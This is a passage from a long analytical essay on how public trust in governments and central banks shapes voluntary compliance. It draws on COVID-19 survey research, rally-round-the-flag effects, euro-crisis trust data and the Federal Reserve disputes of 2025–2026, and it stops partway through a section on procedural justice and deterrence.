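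This helps explain why, as The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* points out, the British complied so well in early 2020 despite fairly low trust in government. Across Lalot and colleagues' whole sample, concern was linked about three times as strongly to compliance as trust was. A government may therefore not notice that distrust weakens compliance while people are frightened, and find out only when the danger seems to recede but the rules still apply.

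High reported compliance could explain part of the result. The average answer to the compliance question was already 4.46 out of 5, and concerned people scored even higher, which left little room for trust to raise their answers. Each survey was also taken at a single point in time, so the data can't show whether anyone's compliance changed when fear wore off.

### How large the effect could be

The table puts the main results for individuals on a common scale.

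| Evidence | Outcome | Change for a one-standard-deviation rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Devine and colleagues, average of 67 studies | Compliance | about 0.11 |
| Lalot and colleagues, less concerned people | Reported compliance | 0.14 |
| Lalot and colleagues, very concerned people | Reported compliance | 0.02, not distinguishable from zero |
| Wright and colleagues, lasting change within a person | Reported compliance | about 0.03 |
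| *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* | Intention to keep a distance | about −0.01, range −0.15 to 0.12 |

A fall of one standard deviation in trust probably lowers compliance by between zero and 0.1 standard deviations, and more likely by less than 0.05. Such a fall in trust would be very large. It would take the British average on the four-point question about whether governments put the nation first from about 1.9 to 1.3, where 1 means "almost never". Even an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would lower average compliance in Lalot and colleagues' lockdown survey only from 4.46 to about 4.39 out of 5.

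Small changes in compliance can still matter in an epidemic, because each infection can lead to others. Bargain and Aminjonov estimated that one standard deviation more trust would have meant about 4,400 fewer deaths in Europe by mid-April 2020, when the total was around 90,000. They call the calculation purely indicative. The same reasoning would not apply to a limit on household water use, where the total benefit is just the sum of what each household saves.

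The evidence that trust affects compliance is strongest for avoidable trips under strict rules, where trust in government had a small effect on both actual and self-reported behavior. Trust in health authorities predicts vaccination better than trust in government does, and the link may be larger than the one for trips, but the evidence comes mostly from comparisons between different people. The evidence that trust affects mask-wearing or handwashing is much weaker.

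Nearly all of these studies measured trust and compliance within the same emergency. The longest follow-up in Conway-Moore and colleagues' review was 34 months. None of the four main bodies of evidence includes a study that followed people who lost trust in one crisis into another. Using this evidence to predict compliance in a later crisis therefore assumes that the link between trust and compliance stays the same when the danger and the rules are different.

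## The rise in trust when a crisis begins, and its decline

In the spring of 2020, trust in many governments rose as they closed schools and ordered people to stay at home. Political scientists call this a rally effect (short for "rally round the flag"), a rise in support for leaders and institutions at the start of a crisis. The effect makes it hard to measure how much an emergency damages trust, because trust that rose sharply at the start will probably fall again even if nobody makes a mistake.

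The idea of a rally effect comes from the political scientist John Mueller. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), he analysed some 300 Gallup readings of presidential approval from 1945 to 1969 and tried to predict them from the president's time in office, major international events, economic slumps and war. He later specified that an event must be international, involve the president directly and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused" to produce a rally. He also found that the public reacted to good and bad events in much the same way (Hetherington and Nelson, *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, 2003). John F. Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, although Mueller attributed this partly to Kennedy being new in office.

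The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the largest rally that Hetherington and Nelson had on record. Approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% to 86% within five days. The share of Americans who trusted the government rose from 30% in March 2001 to 64% two weeks after the attacks. Trust had fallen to about 36% by July 2002, although Bush's approval was still 68% that November.

In an ABC News poll from January 2002, 38% of people trusted the government when the question mentioned the economy, health care and education, and 69% did when it mentioned national security and the War on Terrorism. The difference suggests that trust fell so soon because people had judged the government on security for a few months and then went back to their usual criteria.

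### Why trust rises

Fear may be one cause of the rise in trust. People who feel threatened may put their trust in whoever could protect them, which makes the danger easier to bear. Roccato, Colloca and colleagues (2021), in *Coping with the COVID-19 pandemic through institutional trust*, surveyed 1,070 Italians three times and found that rising trust in institutions reduced their anxiety.

Richard Brody, another political scientist, argued instead that rallies occur when opposition leaders hold back their criticism, leaving journalists with little except support to report. Hetherington and Nelson object that politicians often keep quiet because the public has already rallied. When the Republican John Connally criticised President Carter a day after Iranians seized American hostages in 1979, the public reaction was so hostile that he reversed himself. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that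 patriotism explains why rallies start, and that the opposition's silence does more to explain how long they last.

People may also support the government more simply because they think it made the right decision. The government might keep some of the support it earned this way, whereas support that comes from fear should disappear when the fear does.

### The lockdown or the virus

In March 2020 a survey firm happened to be questioning about 1,000 people in each of 15 Western European countries when seven of the countries began national lockdowns. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) compared people in those seven countries who answered before the lockdown took effect with those who answered after. The later group was about 4 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for the party of the prime minister or president. Its trust in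 government was higher by 2.4% to 3.2% of the length of the answer scale, and its satisfaction with democracy by about 3%.

Bol and colleagues attribute the rise in support to the decision to lock down. They reason that if the epidemic itself had caused the rise, support would have increased with the date or the death toll, but neither had a detectable effect once they accounted for the lockdown. They reached this conclusion by ruling out the epidemic as the cause and did not directly measure whether people thought the lockdown was right.

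Denmark is a harder case for this view. Its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a lockdown on the evening of 11 March, before the country had recorded a COVID-19 death. A survey of unemployed Danes had begun two days earlier. Trust in Frederiksen's administration averaged 4.16 out of 10 among the 852 people who answered before the announcement and 5.57 among the 1,273 who answered afterwards. These respondents had reason to resent the lockdown, since the share who expected to find work within two months fell from 52% to 46%. Trust also rose in the courts and the public sector at large, though the results for parliament and the media were less clear. Danish judges had not decided anything about the lockdown, so gratitude for that decision does not easily explain the increased trust in the courts. Approval of one decision may still spill over to the whole state, as Bol and colleagues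 suggest for democratic institutions.

Dominik Schraff, in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), used a Dutch household survey from the same month and attributed the rise in trust to the virus. The lockdown's apparent effect disappeared once he let trust follow a curve over time, while the effect of infections was robust. As the virus spread, people's views of the economy and their trust in one another also predicted political trust less well than they normally do. Yet Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues (2021), in *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science*, found that the same lockdown did raise trust, especially among people at higher risk of serious illness.

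An invented example shows how similar data can support both conclusions. Suppose that average trust is 50 until 10 March, rises by one point a day to 60 on 20 March as people become frightened, and then stays there. A lockdown begins on 16 March and has no effect. Trust averages 51 over the 15 days before the lockdown and 59.3 over the 15 days from its start, so a simple comparison would suggest that the lockdown raised trust by 8.3 points. Allowing for a steady upward trend reduces this false effect to 4.4 points. Only a method that allows the slope of the trend to change would show that the lockdown had no effect.

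Flexible curves have the opposite weakness, because they can absorb a real jump into the trend. Governments also ordered lockdowns because infections were climbing, so the effects of lockdowns and rising infections are hard to separate in any one country. Comparing seven countries helps only a little, since all seven lockdowns began between 13 and 24 March.

Asking people about their fears avoids some of this problem. Van der Meer, Steenvoorden and Ouattara (2023), in *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag*, surveyed the same Dutch people days before the first lockdown, during it and again in October 2020. They found that fear of infection mattered more to trust than the containment measures did. Kritzinger and colleagues (2021), in *‘Rally round the flag’*, found that Austrians who saw a greater danger to public health trusted their government more, though their opinion of its measures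 also mattered. They also note that support rose in Sweden, which had no lockdown.

Austria's parties had all backed the government's measures, and trust in the government rose sharply before fading within months. Kritzinger and colleagues found no such rise in France, where the left-wing opposition never supported the COVID-19 legislation. Brody's account would predict this difference, but the French also trusted their government less to begin with.

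Fear was probably the larger cause in the first weeks, with approval of the measures adding to it.

### How far trust fell

The best record of the decline comes from Germany. Zoch and Wamsler (2024), in *From rally to reality*, followed 6,501 people through two rounds of interviews before the pandemic and two during it. They averaged each person's trust in nine institutions, from the federal government to the press, on a scale from 1 to 4. This average was 0.14 points above its pre-pandemic level in 2020/21, or about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.09 points below it in 2021/22.

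In Germany, trust in the federal government and parliament was still above its starting level in 2021/22, while trust in the police and social media had dropped below it. The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* (2025) extends the panel to 2023 and reports that trust in the police and print media had still not returned to its earlier levels. This fits poorly with the claim that managing a crisis reduces support for those in charge, since the police, who enforced the rules, fared worse than the politicians who made them. However, Germany changed chancellors in December 2021, midway through the fourth round, which may have raised the government's figure.

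Zoch and Wamsler attribute the later decline partly to long school closures and curfews, but their evidence is thin. When they took local infection rates and restrictions into account, the estimated loss of trust shrank from 0.09 to about 0.05 points, while its standard error grew from 0.01 to 0.05. No single restriction had a statistically significant link with trust in that round.

*Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* (Boehm, Boadu and colleagues, 2023) reports eight surveys of smartphone users in England from October 2020 to December 2021. Around New Year 2021, when cases were at their highest, 28% of respondents had at least a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus. By late March, with vaccination under way and few cases, 44% did. Trust that recovers by 16 points in three months is mostly specific support. The surveys began after the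 early rally had ended, so they can't show whether trust ended below its pre-pandemic level.

New Zealand's government announced its first national lockdown on 23 March 2020, in the middle of a survey of more than 40,000 people. Satisfaction with the government immediately rose by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who voted for Labour, the main governing party, it rose by 0.7 points and stayed up for the next five months. Among people who voted for National, the main opposition party, it rose by 1.7 points but returned to its earlier level after about 60 days. Around the same time, National voters' satisfaction with the economy reached a low of 4.1 out of 10, down from 5.3 just before the announcement. Their trust in politicians in general also rose and had not faded after five months, so the decline was mainly in their approval of this particular government.

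After the September 2001 attacks, approval of President George W. Bush rose by 56 points among Democrats and by 9 among Republicans, most of whom already approved. By October 2002, it had fallen from its peak by 39 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans. Fewer opposition voters approve of a leader before a crisis, so their approval can rise more, and they can account for much of both the rise in overall approval and its later decline.

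### Choosing a baseline

The size of the loss, and even whether there was one, depends on where the count begins.

| Measure | Start to peak | Peak to last reading | Start to last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' trust in government, March 2001 to July 2002 | +34 points | about −28 points | about +6 points |
| New Zealand opposition voters' satisfaction with the government, first 60 days (0 to 10) | +1.7 | −1.7 | about 0 |
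| Germans' average trust in nine institutions, to 2021/22 (1 to 4) | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

Germany's loss of trust is two and a half times as large when measured from the peak as when measured from the pre-pandemic level. The difference is even greater for the federal government and parliament, which were among the institutions that lost the most trust after the first pandemic year but had lost none compared with the years before the pandemic.

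The two-equation model of diffuse support shows why a peak is a poor starting point for measuring changes in trust. If the slow-adjusting public described earlier has goodwill of 60, and fear and approval push perceived performance to +40 for a year, measured trust is 80. If the next year is ordinary, trust falls to 64. A pollster would report a loss of 16 points, although underlying goodwill has grown by 4.

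Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2023), in *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, interviewed people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States in April, June and December 2020. Several measures of support for the political system fell between April and December. People who came to feel more burdened by the pandemic tended to become less supportive, which is evidence of real strain. But April 2020 was close to the height of the rally in some countries, so part of the fall may only be the rally wearing off. Bor and colleagues could compare their results with older surveys, but they had no answers from the same people before April 2020.

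A single reading from before the crisis also can't separate the effect of the crisis from a decline already under way. Presidents, for example, tend to lose approval the longer they serve, so some decline would have happened without an emergency. Two earlier readings can reveal such a trend, and the German panel had two that showed no significant trend. However, poorer and less educated members, who tend to trust less, dropped out of the panel at a higher rate, so the true German loss may be somewhat larger than 0.09.

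### Whether rallies led governments to ask for too much

A government that mistakes a rally for lasting goodwill could make demands that people will not accept for long. Kritzinger and colleagues note that a surge in support helps politicians enact emergency policies. In Bol and colleagues' data, full lockdowns brought extra support but school and workplace closures did not, which could tempt a government towards the strictest option. *The COVID-19 lockdown paradox* raises the related worry that support for democracy rests partly on good performance, which in 2020 came to mean restrictions, more power for unelected experts and less public debate.

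Some of the German results fit this fear. In the first pandemic year, people who had spent longer under local restrictions trusted institutions more, but in the second year they trusted them less. The timing of the first lockdowns does not fit, because a rise in trust that followed a lockdown cannot have caused that lockdown. France also locked down strictly without the rise in trust that Austria had. A better test would compare how long governments with large and small rises in trust kept their restrictions at similar levels of infection.

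People also sometimes supported strict rules when trust in the government was low. When England's third lockdown began in January 2021, only 28% trusted the government to control the virus, but polls cited by Boehm and colleagues found that 85% supported the lockdown and 77% thought it had come too late. People who thought the measures went too far and people who thought they did not go far enough were both less likely to trust the government than those who thought them about right. In New Zealand's next survey, 12% of voters for the opposition National Party were unsure or unwilling to follow all the health ministry's COVID-19 guidance, compared with 3% of Labour voters. Nearly nine in ten National voters still said they would comply, long after their extra satisfaction with the government had gone.

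## Governments and central banks from the 2008 crisis to the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Pandemic surveys cover only a few years, but polls about central banks began before the financial crisis of 2008. Since 1999, pollsters have asked people in the euro countries about the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets their interest rates, and since 2001 they have asked Americans about the head of the Federal Reserve. In 2021 inflation began to climb in most rich countries, and central banks had to manage a second emergency with whatever trust they still had after the first. Inflation kept climbing after central bankers had predicted that it would soon fall.

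### Why governments made central banks independent

A government that sets interest rates has a reason to cut them before an election, because cheaper loans raise spending and employment within months and much of the extra inflation arrives after the vote. But unions and employers can anticipate this inflation. If they expect 5%, unions ask for 5% more pay and firms raise prices to cover it, so the country gets the inflation without any lasting gain in jobs. Many legislatures therefore gave control of interest rates to officials whom voters cannot remove. The purpose, in the words of *Central bank communication with the polarized public*, is to let the Fed "operate independently of short-term political pressures".

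Giving power to unelected officials is easier to defend when their job is narrow. The Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England all aim for 2% annual inflation, and anyone can compare that target with the official inflation rate. The Fed must also pursue high employment, which makes its record harder to judge. Central banks depend mostly on output legitimacy, which is public acceptance based on results, so they weaken the case for giving them power if they miss the target for long or take on work that plainly enriches some people more than others.

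### What compliance means for a central bank

Firms and workers comply voluntarily with a central bank when they set prices and wages as if inflation will be near its target, such as 2%, though no law requires them to. Ehrmann (2024) points out that monetary policy works largely through people's expectations, for instance by affecting longer-term interest rates, which depend on where investors think short-term rates will go.

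A simple rule can show what such compliance is worth:

- Inflation this year = s × 2 + (1 − s) × last year's inflation

Here s is the share of firms that expect inflation to be at the 2% target, while the rest expect it to match last year's rate. Suppose an energy shock pushes inflation to 10% for one year and no other shock follows. If s is 0.8, inflation is 3.6% the next year and 2.3% the year after. If s is 0.2, it is 8.4%, then 7.1%, and still 4.6% five years after the shock. To bring inflation down faster in the second case, the central bank would have to raise interest rates until firms lost customers and workers lost jobs.

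For a central bank, premise 4 (that lost trust lowers later compliance) means that if distrust lowers s, bringing down the next bout of inflation requires more unemployment.

### Quantitative easing and the choice of who gains

The role of central banks, once narrow, widened after 2008. The Fed and the Bank of England had cut short-term interest rates nearly to zero and could not cut them much further, so they turned to quantitative easing (QE), which lowers long-term rates through bond purchases. The ECB began large purchases of government bonds in 2015.

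1. The central bank creates new money electronically, as deposits in the accounts that commercial banks hold with it.
2. It uses the money to buy bonds, mostly government bonds, from investors such as pension funds.
3. The buying raises the price of bonds and so lowers their yield. A bond that pays £3 a year for ever yields 3% if it costs £100 and 2.5% if it costs £120.
4. The sellers now hold cash that earns little, so they buy shares, company bonds and property, and the prices of those rise too.
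5. Firms and households can borrow more cheaply, and people who own assets feel richer. Both groups spend more, which supports jobs and lifts inflation towards the target.

Critics object mainly to the fourth step. If asset prices rise by 10%, a household with £500,000 in shares and property gains £50,000, while a tenant with no savings gains nothing directly and needs a larger deposit to buy a first home. Central bankers answer that the tenant gains from the fifth step, since people without savings suffer most from unemployment, and that ordinary interest-rate changes also shift money between savers and borrowers. They may well be right about the total effect, but this does not address the complaint about who decided, since a parliament would have to vote on such a transfer.

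Officials also choose which bonds to buy, and can favor governments or companies. In the euro area they decide how much of each government's debt to buy. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the side effects of its bond purchases on groups such as savers, tenants and shareholders. Paul Tucker has argued that unelected officials should not make big distributional choices. American lawmakers were less troubled by bond purchases, since they narrowed the Fed's emergency lending in 2010 but left it free to buy government bonds.

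Few surveys ask whether people hold QE against central banks, so it is hard to tell if they do. A German household survey gives a hint. In *Toward a Holistic Approach to Central Bank Trust*, Eickmeier and Petersen (2024) found that people who said competence mattered to their trust in the ECB tended to trust it more. People who gave more weight to values, including the integrity of top central bankers and their concern for wider society, tended to trust it less. A belief that QE favors the rich would produce this pattern, but so would distrust of the ECB for some other reason, if people name values when an interviewer asks them to explain it.

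### Trust in the ECB and in governments after 2008

Trust in the ECB peaked in its early years, when about 60% of people in the euro area trusted it. Net trust, the share of people who trust the bank minus the share who do not, fell sharply in the months after Lehman Brothers failed. It began to recover in June 2009, but only partly.

Net trust in national governments rose in most EU countries until early 2009, a rally effect like the one in spring 2020. The rally ended when the euro area's debt crisis began in autumn 2009. Between spring 2008 and autumn 2010, net trust in the national parliament fell from about +20 to −47 in Spain and from −3 to −69 in Ireland.

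In those first months, people rallied to their national governments but not to the ECB. Trust in the European Commission and the European Parliament also fell, even though voters elect the Parliament, so distance from Brussels and Frankfurt explains at least part of the difference. The ECB still lost more trust than the Parliament did, which may be partly because unelected experts run it.

Economists have mostly looked to the economy to explain the fall in trust. Roth and Gros (2010), in *The financial crisis and citizen trust in the European Central Bank*, found that trust in the ECB had little to do with growth or inflation before the crisis, but followed growth quite closely once the recession began. Trust did not return to its earlier level when growth resumed in 2009, and Roth and Gros concluded that citizens placed much of the blame for the downturn on the ECB.

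Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca, in *Explaining EU Citizens' Trust in the ECB in Normal and Crisis Times*, conclude that what shaped trust changed less in 2008 than the other study suggests. In their analysis, the factors that mattered before the crisis explain the later fall rather well. The economy got worse, and a general fall in trust in European institutions lowered trust in the ECB too. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the euro area had no deep recession between 1999 and 2007, so data from those years could hardly show how people would react to one.

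The difference affects how long the damage was likely to last. If people were judging the ECB by the same standards as before, trust in it should have recovered with the economy. But an economic recovery would not be enough to restore trust if they had come to see the ECB as an institution that causes recessions.

Roth and others later pointed to unemployment as a simpler reason why growth alone had not restored trust. Their panel study, *Crisis and Citizens’ Trust in the European Central Bank*, has 305 observations from 12 euro countries between 1999 and 2012, and compares each country with itself over time. During the crisis, trust in the ECB fell as unemployment rose, and fell furthest in countries on the euro area's periphery. Growth had returned in 2009, but employment had not recovered, and unemployment across the EU rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013.

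None of this shows that people were judging the ECB on its task of keeping prices stable. The survey only asks whether they tend to trust the ECB, and Ehrmann and colleagues warn that respondents could mean very different things by their answers. *Who Supports the ECB* (Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov, 2016) found that actual inflation had no significant effect on support for the ECB between 1999 and 2015, and that personal characteristics mattered more than economic indicators taken together. But inflation was low for most of those years, so people had little reason to think about it. Characteristics such as education can explain who trusts a central bank, but not why trust collapsed within two years, since a population's education does not change that fast.

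### Unemployment and populist votes

Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, asked whether unemployment also lowered trust in elected politicians and changed how people voted. They could compare places where unemployment had changed by very different amounts during the crisis. In Germany it rose briefly and then returned to its earlier level, while in Greece and Spain it passed 20%, and there were also large differences between regions of the same country. Where unemployment rose more, people lost more trust in national and European political institutions, and more of them voted for populist parties.

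The link between unemployment and distrust could run in the other direction, since investors may avoid a region whose residents have good reason to distrust its government. To address this, Algan and colleagues used only the part of the rise in unemployment that could be predicted from a region's economic structure before the crisis, mainly construction's share of output. Regions that depended on construction lost many jobs when the property boom ended, regardless of what their residents thought of politicians. The predicted rise in unemployment was also linked to distrust and populism. The method assumes that dependence on construction affected trust only through jobs, which is doubtful where the boom also brought corrupt planning deals or ruined a local savings bank.

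People were selective about whom they blamed. According to a summary on the economics research site VoxEU, rising unemployment was not linked to distrust of the police or the United Nations, and only weakly to trust in other people. The police had no role in the bank failures, but in Germany they enforced the pandemic rules and did lose trust.

This evidence counts against premise 2, that expert-led crisis management tends to reduce public support. After 2008, trust fell most where people lost their jobs, and trust in parliaments fell as well as trust in the ECB. Spanish construction workers would still have been unemployed if experts had handed every decision back to legislators in 2009. The studies cannot rule out an indirect effect, because central banks influence unemployment and a euro country cannot cut interest rates by itself.

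### The "transitory" inflation of 2021

Prices began to rise quickly in 2021 as economies reopened, and central bankers mostly described the rise as transitory. Fed chair Jerome Powell stopped using the word at the end of November. Two weeks later, Fed policymakers' median forecast for 2022 inflation was still 2.6%, but the actual rate was about 6% on the measure they use. In December 2021, ECB staff forecast that inflation would average 3.2% in 2022, and it averaged 8.4%. The Bank of England predicted in November 2021 that inflation would peak at about 5% the following April, but it peaked at 11.1% in October 2022.

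The Bank of England then commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Fed during the 2008 crisis. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared forecasts made a year ahead with what happened. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

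| Inflation forecasts, one year ahead | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Outside forecasters, UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The Bank of England's forecast errors grew sevenfold, but the average outside forecaster did no better. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, broken supply chains and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks.

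Outside forecasters are a weaker check on the Bank than they appear. Their errors on UK inflation had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. This could mean that everyone faced the same unpredictable shocks, or that forecasters use similar models and read one another's forecasts, of which the Bank's is the best known. Bernanke allows for something like the second explanation when he writes that any failings of method were shared by central banks in general.

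Bernanke found that some of the Bank's key software was out of date and that staff who were busy producing the next forecast had little time to maintain the models. Each new forecast tended to start from the last one with small changes, which could hide changes in the economy. The Oxford economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, call the report's language diplomatic and the failings it exposes deep-seated.

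In a recommendation that bears directly on trust, Bernanke advised the Bank to build models that do not assume that people's long-term inflation expectations are always well anchored, meaning fixed near the target. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* likewise suggests that the Bank first treated the spike as temporary because it relied too heavily on expectations staying anchored. In the rule given earlier, assuming anchored expectations means setting s close to 1. A central bank that does this will forecast a quick return to 2% after almost any shock and see less need to act.

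All the central banks in the review were slow to raise interest rates, starting only in late 2021 or early 2022. The Bank of England raised rates before the Fed and the ECB. In November 2022, it forecast a long, mild recession that never came, so within about a year the British public had heard it greatly underestimate inflation and then underestimate growth.

### Trust while prices rose

Alan Greenspan ran the Fed until early 2006. In each of Gallup's five polls between 2001 and 2005, most Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in him to do the right thing for the economy, according to Gallup's *Confidence in Biden Economic Stewardship Historically Low* (2024). Confidence in his successors, Bernanke and Janet Yellen, never rose above 50%. Bernanke took over more than two years before Lehman failed, so the crisis cannot fully explain the drop. The share of Americans who thought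 the Fed itself was doing a good or excellent job also fell, from 53% in September 2003 to 30% in a poll taken after the crisis, according to RTTNews' *New Gallup Poll Reveals Dissatisfaction With Fed*.

Trust then rose for a time during the pandemic. In December 2020, 42% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the Fed, up 7 points in a month, according to Axios' *Trust in the Fed jumps ahead of December meeting* (2020). Inflation reversed this rise. By April 2022, after inflation had more than doubled in a year, Gallup found that confidence in Powell had dropped at least 10 points to 43%. It was 36% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

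President Joe Biden's rating on the same question fell from 57% to 40% in 2022 and stood at 38% in 2024, one point below Powell's. Public confidence in an elected politician and an unelected expert fell at about the same time and to about the same level, as one would expect if people were angry about prices and blamed everyone in charge. This pattern does not suggest that people blamed experts in particular.

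European surveys show a similar pattern. In *Trust in central banks*, Ehrmann describes a "rapid, substantial and persistent" erosion of trust at many central banks, and links it to the inflation surge, forecast errors and difficulty abandoning earlier promises about interest rates. People in the euro area initially trusted the ECB much more than national political institutions. By 2024, fewer than half trusted it, hardly more than trusted other political institutions.

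Polls of American opinion of the Fed in 2025 gave different results depending on the question. In September, 54% of Americans told Morning Consult that they had some or a lot of trust in the Fed, slightly more than the 51% of late 2023. In a Gallup poll the same month, covered in Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025), fewer than 35% rated its work positively. Morning Consult's question comes closer to measuring diffuse support, and Gallup's to measuring specific support. The Fed is also one of many unpopular institutions. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, reports that average confidence in American institutions was below 30% for the fifth year in a row.

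These averages hide a partisan gap. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, used Gallup's April polls from 2001 to 2023 and found that members of the president's party always had the most confidence in the Fed's chair. Their estimates imply a gap between the president's party and the opposition of about 16 points up to 2008, 20 points from 2009 to 2019 and 31 points from 2020. So people increasingly treat the Fed's chair as part of the president's team, even though the Fed is an independent agency.

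The pattern broke in early 2025, when Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did even though Donald Trump had returned to office. In his first term they had trusted it more. Binder and colleagues suggest that the inflation of 2021 may have done lasting harm to the Fed's reputation among Republicans, or that Republicans have become more sceptical of technocrats regardless of who is president. Only the second explanation would support premise 2. Morning Consult's figures fit the first somewhat better, because Republican trust had risen 8 points from its 2023 level, to 52%, as inflation eased. Trust among Democrats was 61%.

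### Whether distrust raised expected inflation

Binder and colleagues cite work by Christelis and others linking trust in a central bank to people's economic expectations, and they find a correlation between trust and expected inflation in their own data. But trust explains very little of the large differences between the parties' supporters. Supporters of the president's party expect lower inflation even after accounting for their greater trust in the Fed.

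The most telling evidence comes from the survey from early 2025, in which Republicans trusted the Fed less than Democrats did but expected inflation to be about 6 percentage points lower. When Binder and colleagues asked people why they thought the election would change inflation, few mentioned monetary policy. Of those who expected higher inflation, 42% mentioned tariffs, and many people simply named Trump. The researchers also told some participants how the Fed works and who appoints its leaders, but this did little to close the partisan gap in trust.

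Long-run expectations matter most for the target, and they remained largely stable in the United States. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, expected inflation for the coming year rose above 5% in 2022, but expected inflation over the next five to ten years stayed close to 3%. Actual inflation then fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to about 3% a year later, while unemployment remained below 4%. This outcome looks much more like the country in the example above where s is 0.8 than the one where s is 0.2.

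Confidence in Powell was at its lowest in the same period, yet the public still behaved roughly as if inflation would come back down. This counts against premise 4 in the case where economists had the clearest theory of why it should hold. But inflation might have dropped quickly even with poorly anchored expectations, because energy prices fell back and supply chains recovered. The Fed had also raised interest rates steeply, and the increases may have convinced people that inflation would fall even if they didn't trust the officials who made them. Households may also be the wrong group to ask, since firms set prices and investors set long-term interest rates. Investors follow the Fed closely, while one American in six had no opinion of Powell in 2024.

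### The disputes over the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

A central bank can also lose its powers. Trump wanted much lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. By January 2026 the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Powell. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, threatened to block Trump's choice of successor while the investigation continued, according to WHYY's *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026). The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh in May by 54 votes to 45. Warsh thought there was room to lower rates but promised not to take orders from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026).

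On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the removal of Fed Governor Lisa Cook (Almazora, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). She keeps her post while her case continues (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*, 2026). The court held that the Fed, unlike any other agency in Washington, has some independence from the president, but it did not define how much (AP, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). On the same day, it strengthened the president's power to fire other senior officials, which Tippett contrasts with its narrow opinion on Cook (*Federal Reserve independence secures an important, but not final, victory*).

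In *Trump, the Fed and the trust question*, Vigna (2026) considers public trust a bigger pressure on the Fed than the president, the courts or inflation. Polls give only limited support to the idea that low trust led to Trump's attack on the Fed. Powell's 44% approval in a December 2025 Gallup poll was the highest of 13 national leaders (Newser, *The Public Figure With Highest Approval May Be a Surprise*, 2025). YouGov (2026) found in January that 44% of Americans would trust Powell more than Trump to set interest rates, while 18% would trust Trump more. Republican trust in the Fed had also been rising before the dispute reached its height. Binder and colleagues found no sign that the partisan gap in trust changed when Trump first attacked the Fed on Twitter in 2019.

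Low trust among Republicans may still have made the attack less politically risky. In YouGov's poll, 57% of Republicans approved of the investigation into Powell and 14% disapproved, nearly the reverse of the split among Democrats. A president who needs mainly his own party's voters loses little by attacking someone they dislike. People also judged the investigation by what they wanted from the Fed. Those who wanted lower interest rates were about twice as likely to approve of it as to disapprove, while those who wanted rates to stay the same or rise were about four times as likely to disapprove as to approve. Party loyalty explains part of this, since 65% of Republicans wanted lower rates, compared with 35% of Democrats.

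A one-vote majority on a court and a senator willing to hold up a nomination protected the Fed, and neither had to wait for public opinion. In January 2026, only 3% of Americans wanted higher interest rates. On 16 September, with inflation persistent and the war in Iran continuing, the Fed under Warsh raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase in three years, and Warsh left open the possibility of more, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026).

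## Fair procedures, enforcement and voluntary compliance

A central bank can raise interest rates without public trust, but a health minister who wants people to cancel a family dinner has to persuade or threaten them. Deterrence theory holds that people obey when they expect punishment. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that they obey mainly because they consider the authorities legitimate, and that this belief depends heavily on fair treatment. If Tyler is right, a government that drops consultation in an emergency may lose compliance even if its policy is good.

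### Two theories of obedience

Tyler's theory of procedural justice is a causal chain:

1. An authority acts fairly. It lets people put their case (voice), decides without bias (neutrality), treats them with respect, and shows by its honesty and concern that its motives are trustworthy.
2. People come to see the authority as legitimate.
3. They feel a duty to obey it.
4. They comply, even with rules they dislike.

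Fair treatment may not lead people to accept the government's authority, and people who accept it may still be unable to comply. A shopkeeper may find the inspector courteous and still think that the government has no right to close shops. A nurse may feel a strong duty to isolate but be unable to because they share a bedroom with two children.

In deterrence theory, compliance depends on how likely and how severe punishment is. If police fine one breach in a hundred and the fine is €200, breaking the rule costs €2 on average. Doubling either the chance of a fine or its size doubles that cost, but ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, says criminologists have long found that certainty of detection matters much more than harsh penalties.

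The two theories are compatible, and one condition can hold both. A person complies if

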